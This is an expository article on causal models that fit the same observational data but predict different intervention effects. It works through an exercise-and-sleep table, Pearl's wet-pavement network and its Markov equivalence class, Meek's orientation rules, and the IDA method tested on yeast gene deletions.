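# Causal models that fit the same observations but disagree about interventions

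## What a causal model is, and how two can fit the same data

A causal model is a mathematical description of a system. It predicts how often the system's variables take each of their values when nobody interferes, and how those frequencies change when someone sets a variable from outside. An ordinary statistical model predicts only the frequencies without interference. Causal modeling goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the 1920s combined equations with diagrams of arrows. Statisticians, economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists now use causal models to estimate the effects of drugs, policies and other interventions.

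Two causal models are observationally equivalent if they give every possible record of an undisturbed system the same probability. They can still predict different results when somebody acts on the system. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, treat this as one of the main obstacles to learning how brain regions affect one another, because researchers can seldom change the activity of one region and leave the rest alone. The problem is general and arises even with two binary variables.

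### Graphs, equations and independence

A causal graph, often called a DAG (directed acyclic graph), has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the variables downstream of it are its descendants. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the modeller includes. For example, an arrow from alcohol to reaction time becomes two arrows if the modeller adds brain activity between them. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one of any strength.

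A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, of the form Xᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Nᵢ). The noise term Nᵢ stands for all the causes of Xᵢ that the modeller left out. The noise terms must be independent of one another, so a factor that influences two of the variables must be included in the graph as a variable. Such a factor is called a confounder, or a latent confounder if nobody has measured it.

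The sign := marks an assignment, which has a direction. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example y = βx + u, where x is the severity of a disease and y is the severity of a symptom. Read as an assignment, y := βx + u means that treating the disease changes the symptom, but suppressing the symptom does not change the disease. Read as ordinary algebra, the equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which a reader might take to mean that the symptom causes the disease.

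Drawing values for the noise terms and solving the equations gives the observational distribution, the joint probabilities of the measured variables when nobody interferes. It always satisfies the Markov condition: once the values of a variable's parents are known, the variable is independent of everything that is not its descendant. In an equivalent form, the joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable,

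P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ.

The graph also settles which variables further apart must be independent. The test, called d-separation, examines every path between two variables, whichever way its arrows point, and checks whether something blocks it. To condition on a variable means to look only at cases that share a value of it. Three kinds of junction can occur on a path:

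- Chain, A → B → C: the path is open, and conditioning on B blocks it.
- Fork, A ← B → C: the path is open, and conditioning on B blocks it.
- Collider, A → B ← C: the path is blocked, and conditioning on B or on a descendant of B opens it.

If a set of variables Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z in any distribution the graph can produce. Colliders surprise people because conditioning on a common effect can make its independent causes dependent. In Pearl's example, two coins are tossed independently. If a witness reports that at least one landed tails, and we then learn that the first landed heads, we can infer that the second landed tails.

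The Markov condition lets us infer independences in the data from a graph. Reasoning from independences back to a graph usually requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph and none results from effects that cancel out.

### Setting a variable from outside

The intervention do(X = x) sets X to the value x by some means that overrides its usual causes. In the model, one deletes the equation for X, writes X := x in its place and leaves every other equation as it was. Strotz and Wold proposed this "wiping out" of equations in 1960, and Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, built a general method on it. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into X. In the product above, it removes the factor for X:

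P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable except X,

for outcomes in which X has the value x, and zero for all others. This is the truncated product formula. Every factor left on the right is an ordinary conditional probability of the undisturbed system. Someone who knows the graph, and has measured X and its parents along with the outcome, can therefore work out the effect of an intervention without ever performing it.

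The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a numerical example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. The deficiency causes both the banana eating and the migraines, and bananas have no effect on migraines. In her records, she gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she doesn't. To find the probability of a migraine if she is made to eat a banana, we drop the factor for bananas and add up what remains: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The probability is also 0.26 if she is kept from eating one.

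That sum is a case of adjustment, which in general reads

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

We compare cases within each level of Z, then average the results, weighting each level by its share of the whole population. The plain conditional probability P(y | x) instead weights each level by its share of the cases where X = x. Cheryl is deficient on about 69% of her banana days but on 20% of all days, and this difference produces the entire apparent effect of bananas.

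Pearl's back-door criterion for choosing Z requires that Z contain no descendant of X and that it block every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. Adjusting for every recorded variable can bias the estimate, because one of the variables may be a collider, and conditioning on a collider opens a path that was blocked.

### One table and three models

Suppose that a very large survey records two things about each person, whether they exercise regularly (X = 1) and whether they sleep well (Y = 1), with these invented frequencies:

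| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each value of each variable has probability 0.5. Of those who exercise, 80% sleep well, compared with 20% of those who don't, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. The table is symmetrical, so P(X=1 | Y=1) is also 0.8.

In the first model, X → Y, exercise improves sleep. A fair coin determines X, and Y equals X with probability 0.8. The probability that X = 1 and Y = 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as in the table, and similar calculations give the other cells. Setting do(X=1) removes the factor P(X) and leaves P(Y | X=1) unchanged, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.8.

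In the second model, Y → X, sleeping well gives people the energy to exercise. The fair coin now determines Y, and X agrees with Y with probability 0.8, which gives the same four cells as before. But do(X=1) now removes the factor P(X | Y) and leaves P(Y) unchanged. Making people exercise therefore has no effect on their sleep, and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5.

In the third model, neither X nor Y affects the other. A latent variable U, say having an undemanding job, equals 1 for half the population. X always equals U, and Y equals U with probability 0.8. This model also gives the joint probabilities in the table. Under do(X=1), the factor P(X | U) drops out, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

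The second and third models make the same predictions for every intervention on X but different ones for interventions on Y. If someone makes people sleep well, the second model predicts that 80% of them will exercise, while the third predicts that the figure will stay at 50% because X still copies U.

| Model | Y=1 among those seen with X=1 | Y=1 under do(X=1) | X=1 under do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
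| X → Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y → X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| X ← U → Y | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A larger survey would not help, because each person's record has the same probability, either 0.4 or 0.1, under all three models. A sample of any size therefore fits them equally well. Weichwald and Peters make the same point with two models of three continuous variables with normally distributed noise. Setting the first variable to 3 leaves the second with mean 0 and variance 1 in one model, but gives it mean 1.5 and variance 0.5 in the other. Both models assign the same likelihood to any finite sample, so a program that searches for the best fit may settle on either, depending on its starting values or on rounding. More data does not make causal assumptions matter less either. Pearl contrasts them with a Bayesian's prior beliefs about the parameters of a distribution, which matter less as the sample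 grows.

A causal quantity is identifiable, given some assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and share an observational distribution also agree on that quantity. Pearl notes that two models with the same distribution over the observed variables but different effects are enough to prove that a quantity is not identifiable. The exercise table does this for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). If we assume that sleep does not affect exercise and that the two have no common cause, we can recover the value 0.8. Both assumptions are causal, and no joint distribution of X and Y can confirm either. Without them, values other than 0.8 and 0.5 are also possible, because models can combine an arrow with a hidden cause. These values fall within bounds that the cholestyramine trial will illustrate.

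### Agreement on independences, on data and on actions

"Equivalent" has several meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. Two graphs over the same variables are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent because neither implies any independence. Markov equivalence does not depend on the specific probabilities. If only 70% of those who exercise slept well, X → Y would still be a candidate graph, but the observational distribution would be different.

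Two complete models, with their equations and noise, are observationally equivalent if their whole observational distributions are the same. They are interventionally equivalent if their distributions under every intervention are also the same. Interventional equivalence therefore implies observational equivalence, as *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) sets out, but the exercise models show that the converse is false.

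The gap between these last two relations comes from differences in the arrows or from hidden causes. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proves that two models with independent noise, the same graph and the same observational distribution agree on all interventions. So if all the variables in the graph are measured, people who accept the same graph and the same data must also agree about the effects of actions.

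Models can also agree on some interventions but not others. A trial that randomised only exercise, however large, could not distinguish Y → X from X ← U → Y, and a trial that randomised only sleep could not distinguish X → Y from X ← U → Y. It takes both trials to be sure of telling all three apart. This matches the general worst case that Weichwald and Peters report, in which d measured variables may require as many as d separate experiments if hidden variables are possible, even assuming faithfulness and no loops.

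Two causal models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened to a particular person. In a hypothetical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, 11% of people exposed to asbestos get lung cancer, compared with 6% of everyone else. It could be that 6% of people get the disease regardless and asbestos causes it in another 5%. Or asbestos could cause it in 11% and prevent it in a different 6% who would otherwise have got it. Both accounts predict the same results for every intervention, but they differ on the chance that an exposed person with lung cancer would have avoided it without the asbestos, which is about 45% on the first account and 100% on the second.

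### Passive data and randomised actions

Passive data are records of a system in which every variable took its value in the usual way, and they may include actions. Pearl takes an example from the statistician William Cochran, in which farmers fumigate their soil against eelworms to raise their oat yields. The farmers insist on choosing the plots themselves, and their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody counted and which is strongly correlated with this year's. Records of these fumigations are still passive data, because the farmers' reasons for fumigating are tied to the outcome. Similarly, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* says that the effect of doubling a price cannot be determined from past sales data alone, since customers may respond to the new price in ways that do not appear in those data.

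Randomisation can distinguish these models because it produces data from a distribution on which they differ. If a coin toss decides who exercises, the coin replaces the equation for X, and no arrow leads into X from sleep or from U. Any remaining dependence between X and Y must come from an influence of X on Y. In the exercise example, the first model predicts that the randomised trial will reproduce the original table, with 0.4 and 0.1 in the same cells, while the other two predict 0.25 in all four cells.

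Researchers must be sure, though, that the coin toss really amounts to do(X). An exercise class at seven in the morning also changes when people get up, which may affect their sleep. Defining an intervention on X as any action that changes X and leaves the model's other conditional probabilities alone can make the model impossible to refute. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that a natural reading of this definition is circular, because every model that fits the observational data then counts as correct about interventions too. If the class left sleep unchanged, someone who believes X → Y could always reply that the class was not a true intervention on exercise. Researchers therefore have to settle, on other grounds and before the results come in, what the action changes and what it leaves alone.

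The first cases are a wet pavement network and a study of yeast genes, where the analysis assumes no hidden causes and only the direction of some arrows is in doubt. The next cases introduce cancelling effects and hidden common causes, which leave more in doubt. Later cases examine how the form of the equations, a change of policy, or an experiment can help. The last two cases concern AI systems that learn from records of someone else's choices.

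## A wet pavement network and the graphs equivalent to it

Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, describes a network of five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery. The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement tends to be slippery. The graph therefore has five arrows: season → rain, season → sprinkler, rain → wet, sprinkler → wet and wet → slippery. Its joint distribution is the product

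P(season) P(rain | season) P(sprinkler | season) P(wet | rain, sprinkler) P(slippery | wet).

Suppose an analyst has many years of daily records of all five variables but doesn't know the arrows. Even if there are no latent confounders and faithfulness holds, two other graphs fit the records exactly as well as Pearl's, and one of them predicts that switching on the sprinkler will change the season.

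### When two graphs are equivalent

Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that Markov equivalence between causal graphs over the same variables depends on just two features, the skeleton and the v-structures. Two graphs that match in both are equivalent, and two that differ in either are not. The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point to the same variable from two variables that no arrow joins. The only v-structure in Pearl's network is rain → wet ← sprinkler. All the graphs with the same skeleton and v-structures form a Markov equivalence class.

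The skeletons must match because the independences determine which variables are adjacent. If an arrow joins X and Y, conditioning on other variables cannot block that path, since no variable lies between them. If X and Y are not adjacent, some set always separates them. The graph has no directed cycles, so at least one of X and Y is not a descendant of the other. If X is not a descendant of Y, then by the Markov condition Y is independent of X given Y's parents.

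A similar argument covers the v-structures. Suppose C is adjacent to both A and B, but A and B are not adjacent to each other. Every set that d-separates A from B must exclude C if C is a collider, and must include C if the three variables form a chain or a fork. So if two graphs imply the same independences, C is a collider in both or in neither. The argument fails when A and B are adjacent, because then no set separates them, which is why the theorem does not require equivalent graphs to share colliders of that kind.

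Conversely, graphs with the same skeleton and v-structures imply the same independences. Verma and Pearl prove this by showing that every open path in one graph has a counterpart in the other. A later result about reversing single arrows, described below, makes the same fact easier to see.

### Three graphs out of 32

The analyst can now find every graph that fits the records. Of the ten pairs of variables, five are independent given some set of the others:

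- Rain and sprinkler, given the season.
- Season and wet, given rain and sprinkler.
- Slippery and each of season, rain and sprinkler, given wet.

The other five pairs stay dependent whatever the analyst conditions on, so they form the edges of the skeleton. Each edge can point either way, which gives 2⁵ = 32 orientations.

Rain and sprinkler are not adjacent, but both are adjacent to wet. Season alone separates them, and wet is not in that set, so wet must be a collider. This fixes rain → wet and sprinkler → wet and leaves eight ways to orient the remaining edges.

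If the line between wet and slippery pointed towards wet, it would form a new v-structure with rain → wet, because rain and slippery are not adjacent. The records rule this out, since rain and slippery are independent given wet. The arrow must therefore be wet → slippery, and four orientations remain.

Those four differ only in the two lines at the season. If both pointed towards the season, rain → season ← sprinkler would be a v-structure, but the season separates rain from sprinkler and so cannot be a collider between them. The remaining three orientations all pass the test:

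- Season-first: rain ← season → sprinkler, which is Pearl's graph.
- Rain-first: rain → season → sprinkler.
- Sprinkler-first: sprinkler → season → rain.

A CPDAG, or completed partially directed acyclic graph, represents the whole class in one drawing. It has an arrow wherever an edge points the same way in every member and a plain line wherever the direction differs. Here it has arrows from rain to wet, from sprinkler to wet and from wet to slippery, and plain lines from the season to rain and to the sprinkler. The two plain lines cannot both become arrows into the season, because that would create a new v-structure.

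### What the three graphs predict

We can compare predictions by simplifying the season to two values, dry and rainy, each covering half the days, and inventing some frequencies. The sprinkler is on for 60% of dry-season days and 10% of rainy-season days. It rains on 10% of dry-season days and 50% of rainy-season days. Overall, the sprinkler is on for 35% of days and it rains on 30%. The table gives the probabilities that follow from the truncated product formula.

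| Graph | Dry season under do(sprinkler on) | Rain under do(sprinkler on) | Dry season under do(rain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season-first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Rain-first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Sprinkler-first | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

In the sprinkler-first graph the sprinkler has no causes, so the other variables have the same probabilities whether someone switches it on or finds it on. Of the days when it is on, 86% fall in the dry season, and the graph represents that association as an effect of the sprinkler. In Pearl's graph, someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but Pearl (2019) stresses in *Probabilistic Reasoning* that nobody should draw those conclusions after turning it on deliberately.

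The graphs also make different predictions about the pavement. Suppose rain always wets it and the sprinkler wets it with probability 0.8 on a day without rain. Under do(sprinkler on), the probability of a wet pavement is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.86 in the season-first and rain-first graphs. It is about 0.83 in the sprinkler-first graph because that graph predicts less rain. Effect estimates also vary across an equivalence class in the yeast study in the next section.

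We know from astronomy, not from the daily records, that nothing in the network causes the season. Once the analyst adds this fact, both plain lines must point away from the season, and only Pearl's graph remains. Pearl suggests asking experts for this kind of knowledge, namely which variable responds to which. Weaker knowledge may not be enough to settle on one graph. For example, ruling out only sprinkler → season still leaves two.

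### Meek's orientation rules

Listing every orientation is tedious for larger networks. *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (Meek, 1995) gives rules for working out the forced arrows one at a time. The procedure starts with the skeleton and the v-structures, then turns a plain line into an arrow wherever the opposite direction would create a new v-structure or a loop.

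1. If A → B and B — C, and A and C are not adjacent, then B → C. An arrow from C to B would make a v-structure at B.
2. If A → B → C and A — C, then A → C. The opposite arrow would close a loop.
3. If A has plain lines to B, C and D, with C → B and D → B, and C and D are not adjacent, then A → B. With B → A instead, C and D would both have to point to A to avoid loops, and they would form a new v-structure there.
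4. If A has plain lines to B and C, with C → D → B, and A and D are adjacent but B and C are not, then A → B. With B → A instead, avoiding a v-structure at A would require A → C, which closes the loop A → C → D → B → A.

In the pavement network, rule 1 gives wet → slippery, and no rule applies to the season's lines. Rule 3 would apply if the season also affected the pavement directly, for example through morning dew. The season would then have plain lines to rain, sprinkler and wet, and rule 3 would change the last of these to season → wet.

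Meek proved that the first three rules are complete, meaning that once none of them applies, each remaining plain line points one way in some member of the class and the other way in another. The result is therefore the CPDAG. The fourth rule is needed when the analyst adds background knowledge about which arrows the graph must or must not contain. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) applies the same rules to tiered knowledge, which places variables in an order, such as by time.

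One piece of background knowledge can settle several lines. Requiring rain → season would also force season → sprinkler by rule 1, because rain and sprinkler are not adjacent. Requiring season → rain would leave the line between season and sprinkler open, since season → rain appears in both the season-first and sprinkler-first graphs. Requiring slippery → wet would make Meek's procedure return failure, because no graph combines that arrow with the independences in the records.

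Repeatedly searching for places to apply the rules can be slow. *Practical Algorithms for Orientations of Partially Directed Graphical Models* (Luttermann, Wienöbst and Liśkiewicz, 2023) gives a worst-case running time of order n⁴m for n variables and m edges. Finding any one member of the class and then working out which of its arrows are forced takes time of order n³.

### Reversing one arrow at a time

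The graphs in a class are also connected by reversals of single arrows. Chickering (1995), in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, calls an arrow X → Y covered if X and Y have the same parents, apart from X itself. Reversing a single arrow produces an equivalent graph exactly when the arrow is covered.

Season → rain is covered in Pearl's graph, because the season has no parents and the season is rain's only parent. Reversing it gives the rain-first graph. In the product formula, the reversal only rewrites two factors,

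P(season) P(rain | season) = P(rain) P(season | rain),

and leaves the rest alone. The same step works for any covered arrow. If Z stands for the parents that X and Y share, then P(x | z) P(y | x, z) and P(y | z) P(x | y, z) are both equal to P(x, y | z).

The edge rain → wet is not covered, because sprinkler is a parent of wet but not of rain. Reversing the edge would remove the v-structure at wet.

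Chickering proved that reversing covered arrows one at a time can turn any graph in an equivalence class into any other, with one reversal for each arrow on which the two graphs differ. The rain-first and sprinkler-first graphs differ on two arrows. In the rain-first graph, rain → season → sprinkler, the arrow season → sprinkler is not yet covered, because the season has rain as a parent and the sprinkler does not. Reversing rain → season first gives Pearl's graph, where season → sprinkler is covered, and reversing that arrow gives the sprinkler-first graph. Since each reversal preserves the set of distributions that the graph can represent, Chickering's result also explains why a shared skeleton and shared v-structures are enough for equivalence.

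Equivalent graphs therefore also have the same number of parameters. With Pearl's four seasons and yes-or-no values for everything else, the season-first graph needs 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 17 probabilities. The rain-first graph needs 1 for rain, 6 for the season given rain, and 4 + 4 + 2 for the other three variables, which is also 17.

Many programs that learn graphs from data rank candidates by a score such as AIC or BIC, which is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameters minus a penalty for the number of parameters. Chickering showed that such scores are equal for all graphs in an equivalence class.

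### How large the classes are

The pavement network's equivalence class contains three graphs, and many other classes are about as small. Gillispie and Perlman (2001), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted every class for up to ten variables.

| Variables | Equivalence classes | Classes per graph |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.440 |
| 5 | 8,782 | 0.300 |
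| 10 | about 1.12 × 10¹⁸ | 0.268 |

The ratio of classes to graphs appeared to be levelling off near 0.267, or an average of just under four graphs per class. At ten variables the average was 3.73, and about 27.5% of classes contained a single graph. For those classes, independences alone would determine the direction of every arrow.

An equivalence class is largest when every pair of variables is adjacent. Such a graph has no v-structures and implies no independences, so the class has one member for each ordering of the variables. That makes n! members, or 3,628,800 for ten variables. A chain of n variables without v-structures has a class of n members, one for each variable where the arrows can begin.

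Schmid and Sly (2022) proved in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that the ratio of classes to graphs approaches a positive constant as the number of variables grows. They also proved that the expected size of a uniformly random graph's class stays below a fixed bound, however many variables there are. This average differs from Gillispie and Perlman's because a random graph is more likely to come from a large class. With three variables, there are 25 graphs in 11 classes, so the average class has about 2.3 members, but a random graph's class has about 3.2 members on average.

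Neither average is very informative about a particular problem, because both weight all graphs equally and most of the possible graphs on many variables are dense. In a uniformly random graph on 100 variables, a typical variable has direct links to about fifty others. Few of the graph's arrows are covered, because two adjacent variables rarely share all their other parents. Researchers usually expect real systems to have far fewer direct links.

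Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) studied sparse random graphs in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*. They included each possible arrow with a small probability p and discarded any graph that contained a loop. If p shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of variables, each variable keeps roughly the same number of neighbours as the network grows, and the size of the equivalence class is very likely to grow almost exponentially with n.

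The proof counts covered arrows. When a variable's only parent has no parents of its own, the arrow between them is covered. If k covered arrows have no variables in common, reversing one leaves the others covered, so the class has at least 2ᵏ members. For example, a network of ten separate cause-and-effect pairs has only 20 variables, but its class has 1,024 members.

Jahn and colleagues also relaxed two other assumptions, one at a time, while keeping the graphs uniformly random. Allowing latent confounders makes the expected class size grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a multiple of n². Allowing loops makes it grow at least exponentially in n. The small average class size therefore depends on assuming that all graphs are equally likely and that they have no latent confounders or loops.

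Analysts can instead compute the size of their own class. In the CPDAG, the plain lines within each connected group of variables can be oriented independently of the other groups, so the class size is the product of the number of valid orientations for each group. The pavement network has one such group, rain — season — sprinkler, which has three valid orientations. A large group may have too many orientations to list, but Wienöbst and co-authors published a method in 2021 that counts them in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables.

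The size of a class is only a rough guide to how much it leaves undetermined about interventions. The pavement class is small, but a sprinkler can change the season in some of its graphs and not in others. In all 1,024 graphs for the ten separate pairs, acting on one pair has no effect on the other nine.

### The same independences and the same distributions

Markov equivalence concerns only independences, but it is closely related to observational equivalence when the graph is the only restriction on the model. If all variables are discrete and each conditional probability can take any value, a graph can represent every distribution that satisfies its independences, so Markov equivalent graphs can represent exactly the same distributions. For any probabilities chosen in one graph, the matching probabilities in the other can be calculated with Bayes' rule, as they were for season and rain.

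The same holds for linear equations with normally distributed noise if the coefficients and noise variances are unrestricted. If X and Y have a joint normal distribution, each is a linear function of the other plus independent normal noise, so a covered arrow can point either way. *Complexity analysis of Bayesian learning of high-dimensional DAG models* (2021) proves that reversing a covered arrow also leaves the model's score on a finite sample unchanged.

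Restrictions on the equations can rule out one of two otherwise equivalent graphs. Consider a rain gauge that gives the wrong reading 10% of the time, whether or not it has rained, in a place where it rains on 20% of days. Suppose the analyst doesn't know which variable is the cause, but knows that the effect differs from the cause at the same rate for both values of the cause. The model rain → gauge fits, with an error rate of 10%. For gauge → rain to give the same joint distribution, rain would have to differ from the gauge on 31% of the days when the gauge reads "rain" and on 3% of the days when it reads "dry". These rates are unequal, so the restriction rules out gauge → rain. If it rained on half of all days, however, both rates would be 10% and the restriction would allow both models.

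Equal noise variances work similarly in linear models. If X and Y are the only variables and their noise terms have the same variance, the effect must have a larger variance than the cause, which reveals the direction. *D'ya like DAGs?* (Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden, 2021) lists two better-known restrictions that can determine the graph: linear equations with non-Gaussian noise and nonlinear equations with additive noise. The altitude and temperature case relies on restrictions of this kind. In each case, the extra information is only as reliable as the assumption about the equations.

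The two kinds of equivalence can also differ when a graph has latent variables. When every variable is measured, independences are the only constraints that an unrestricted discrete model places on the data. *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (2025) explains that a graph with latent variables can also imply inequalities between the observed probabilities, which are hard to find. Two such graphs may therefore imply the same independences among the measured variables and still allow different distributions.

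## Yeast gene deletions and effects estimated without the full graph

A biologist can delete one gene from yeast and measure how the activity of every other gene changes. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so testing them all means growing thousands of mutant strains. Measuring undisturbed cells takes less work, and because gene activity varies between cultures, the measurements show which genes' activity levels are correlated. In *Estimating High-Dimensional Intervention Effects from Observational Data*, Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009) asked what such measurements reveal about the effect of changing a single gene when the causal graph is unknown.

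The method is called IDA, short for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent". Because the data determine the graph only up to its equivalence class, IDA calculates the effect in each member of the class and reports all the results. It assumes no latent confounders or loops, faithfulness, and a joint normal distribution. With normal variables, the effect of X on Y is a single number, the change in the mean of Y when someone raises X by one unit.

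### One regression for each possible set of parents

IDA starts by estimating the CPDAG, usually with the PC algorithm. PC begins with a line between every pair of variables. It removes the line between two variables if they are uncorrelated, then if they are uncorrelated given one neighbour, then given two, and so on. It then orients the v-structures and applies Meek's rules. Maathuis and Nandy (2015) explain in *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* that PC needs to condition only on neighbours because two variables without an arrow between them are independent given the parents of one of them.

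If the graph were known, one regression would give the effect. The parents of X satisfy the back-door criterion, so the effect of X on Y is the coefficient of X when we regress Y on X and its parents. If Y is a parent of X, the effect is zero. The rest of the graph doesn't matter, so IDA needs only the possible sets of parents of X, which it gets from the arrows and plain lines at X in the CPDAG.

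The basic version of IDA lists every graph in the class and runs the regression for each. With nine possible causes, this took Maathuis and colleagues about 18 seconds on average, and the program could not reliably handle graphs of 15 or more variables. Their local version examines only the plain lines that meet X. For every subset of the variables joined to X by those lines, it checks whether making the subset's members parents of X would create a new v-structure at X, as happens when two members are not adjacent. If not, it runs the regression.

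Maathuis and colleagues proved that arrows that pass the local check at X never force a loop or a v-structure somewhere else in the graph. Every subset that passes the check belongs to the parents of X in at least one complete graph of the class. The local version therefore finds exactly the same distinct effects as the full list, and it took under three seconds with 99 possible causes. The only information it loses is how many graphs give each effect.

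In a simple example, the activities of three genes, X, Z and Y, each have variance 1. The correlation is 0.6 between X and Z, 0.5 between Z and Y, and 0.3 between X and Y. Since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, X and Y are independent given Z, and the CPDAG is the chain X — Z — Y, which represents three DAGs.

| Graph | Parents of Z | Effect of Z on Y | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | X | 0.5 | 0.3 |
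| X ← Z → Y | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| X ← Z ← Y | Y | 0 | 0 |

To find the effect of Z on Y in the first graph, we regress Y on Z and X. The coefficient of Z is (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.5. In the second graph Z has no parents, so the coefficient is the correlation, 0.5. In the third graph Y causes Z, so changing Z does not affect Y.

The local version reaches the same answers by trying four parent sets for Z: none, X alone, Y alone, and both. It rejects the last because X and Y are not adjacent. For the effect of X on Y, it tries two parent sets for X, none and Z alone, and returns 0.3 and 0 once each. But the effect is 0 in two of the three graphs, so averaging the local results would not give the average over the class.

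### What the smallest effect tells an experimenter

An experimenter with thousands of genes to choose from needs a ranking. IDA ranks each gene by the smallest absolute value in its set of possible effects. If the assumptions hold and the estimates are accurate, the gene's true effect is at least that large, whichever graph is correct.

Ranking genes by their smallest possible effect is conservative. In the chain, the smallest possible effect of Z on Y is 0, so Z would be at the bottom of the list even though its effect is 0.5 in two of the three graphs. A low score can mean that a gene has no effect or that the data don't determine its effect.

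The smallest effect can also be well above zero when the graphs disagree. In the pavement network, suppose the pavement stays dry when there is no rain and the sprinkler is off. With the frequencies used earlier, turning the sprinkler on instead of off raises the probability of a wet pavement by 0.56 in the season-first and rain-first graphs and by 0.45 in the sprinkler-first graph. Someone who could not choose between the graphs would still know that the sprinkler raises the probability by at least 0.45.

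A regression of Y on all the other variables can misstate a variable's total effect on Y, because it holds fixed the variables through which that variable acts. In an example from Maathuis and colleagues, each unit increase in X₂ directly raises Y by 2. It also raises X₁ and X₃ by 0.8 each, and a unit increase in either of these lowers Y by 1. A regression on all three gives X₂ a coefficient of 2, the largest in size, but the total effect of X₂ is 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, the smallest in size.

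Maathuis and colleagues first applied IDA to a bacterium that makes riboflavin (vitamin B₂), using 71 samples and 4,088 genes. At their chosen setting, 77.5% of the genes had only one possible effect on riboflavin production, and no gene had more than five. Only one gene was in the top ten of both IDA and Lasso, a regression method that handles more variables than samples by setting most coefficients to zero. Without experiments on the bacterium, the researchers could not tell which list was better.

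### The test on deleted genes

*Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (Maathuis, Colombo, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2010) applied IDA to the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 cultures of undisturbed yeast. It then compared the predictions with measurements from 234 strains, each of which lacked one gene. Each deletion could affect the 5,360 other genes, so there were 234 × 5,360 effects to predict, or about 1.25 million.

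They counted a prediction as a hit if the measured effect was among the largest 10%. The table shows how many of each method's 50 strongest predictions were hits. Elastic-net is a regression method similar to Lasso.

| Method | Hits among the top 50 |
|---|---|
| IDA | 33 |
| Lasso | 10 |
| Elastic-net | 8 |
| Random guessing | about 5 |

IDA kept its lead at cutoffs ranging from the largest 1% of effects to the largest 50%. The comparison also included simulated data from five networks of ten genes each. In one test on these data, which took each method's ten strongest predictions from each network, IDA had 16 hits out of 50, compared with 5 for Lasso and 6 for Elastic-net. IDA did no better than Lasso on two of the five networks.

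These scores measure how well IDA finds large effects. They do not show that the estimated sizes are right, or that the true effects exceed IDA's lower bounds. An experimenter choosing which genes to delete next mainly needs the ranking, and Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues recommend using IDA for that purpose and then running experiments.

### Later doubts about the test

The 2010 result depends "in a rather sensitive way" on the definition of a hit, according to *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016). Bühlmann was an author of both papers. The 2016 paper proposes a stricter rule, under which a deletion has a strong effect only if the measurements of the deleted gene and the affected gene both fall outside the range of all their other measurements. In a larger yeast data set, with 160 undisturbed samples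 and 1,479 deletions, only about 0.1% of the possible effects qualify.

IDA did much worse on this larger data set. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, counted a hit if the deletion pushed the affected gene into the highest or lowest 1% of its usual values, as happened in 9.2% of the pairs. Two of IDA's eight strongest predictions were hits. Random guessing would produce two or more hits about 16% of the time, so eight predictions are too few to show that IDA was useless, but they don't support the earlier success rate of 66%. The method Peters and colleagues proposed got six hits, but it had the advantage of training on other deletions as well as on undisturbed cells.

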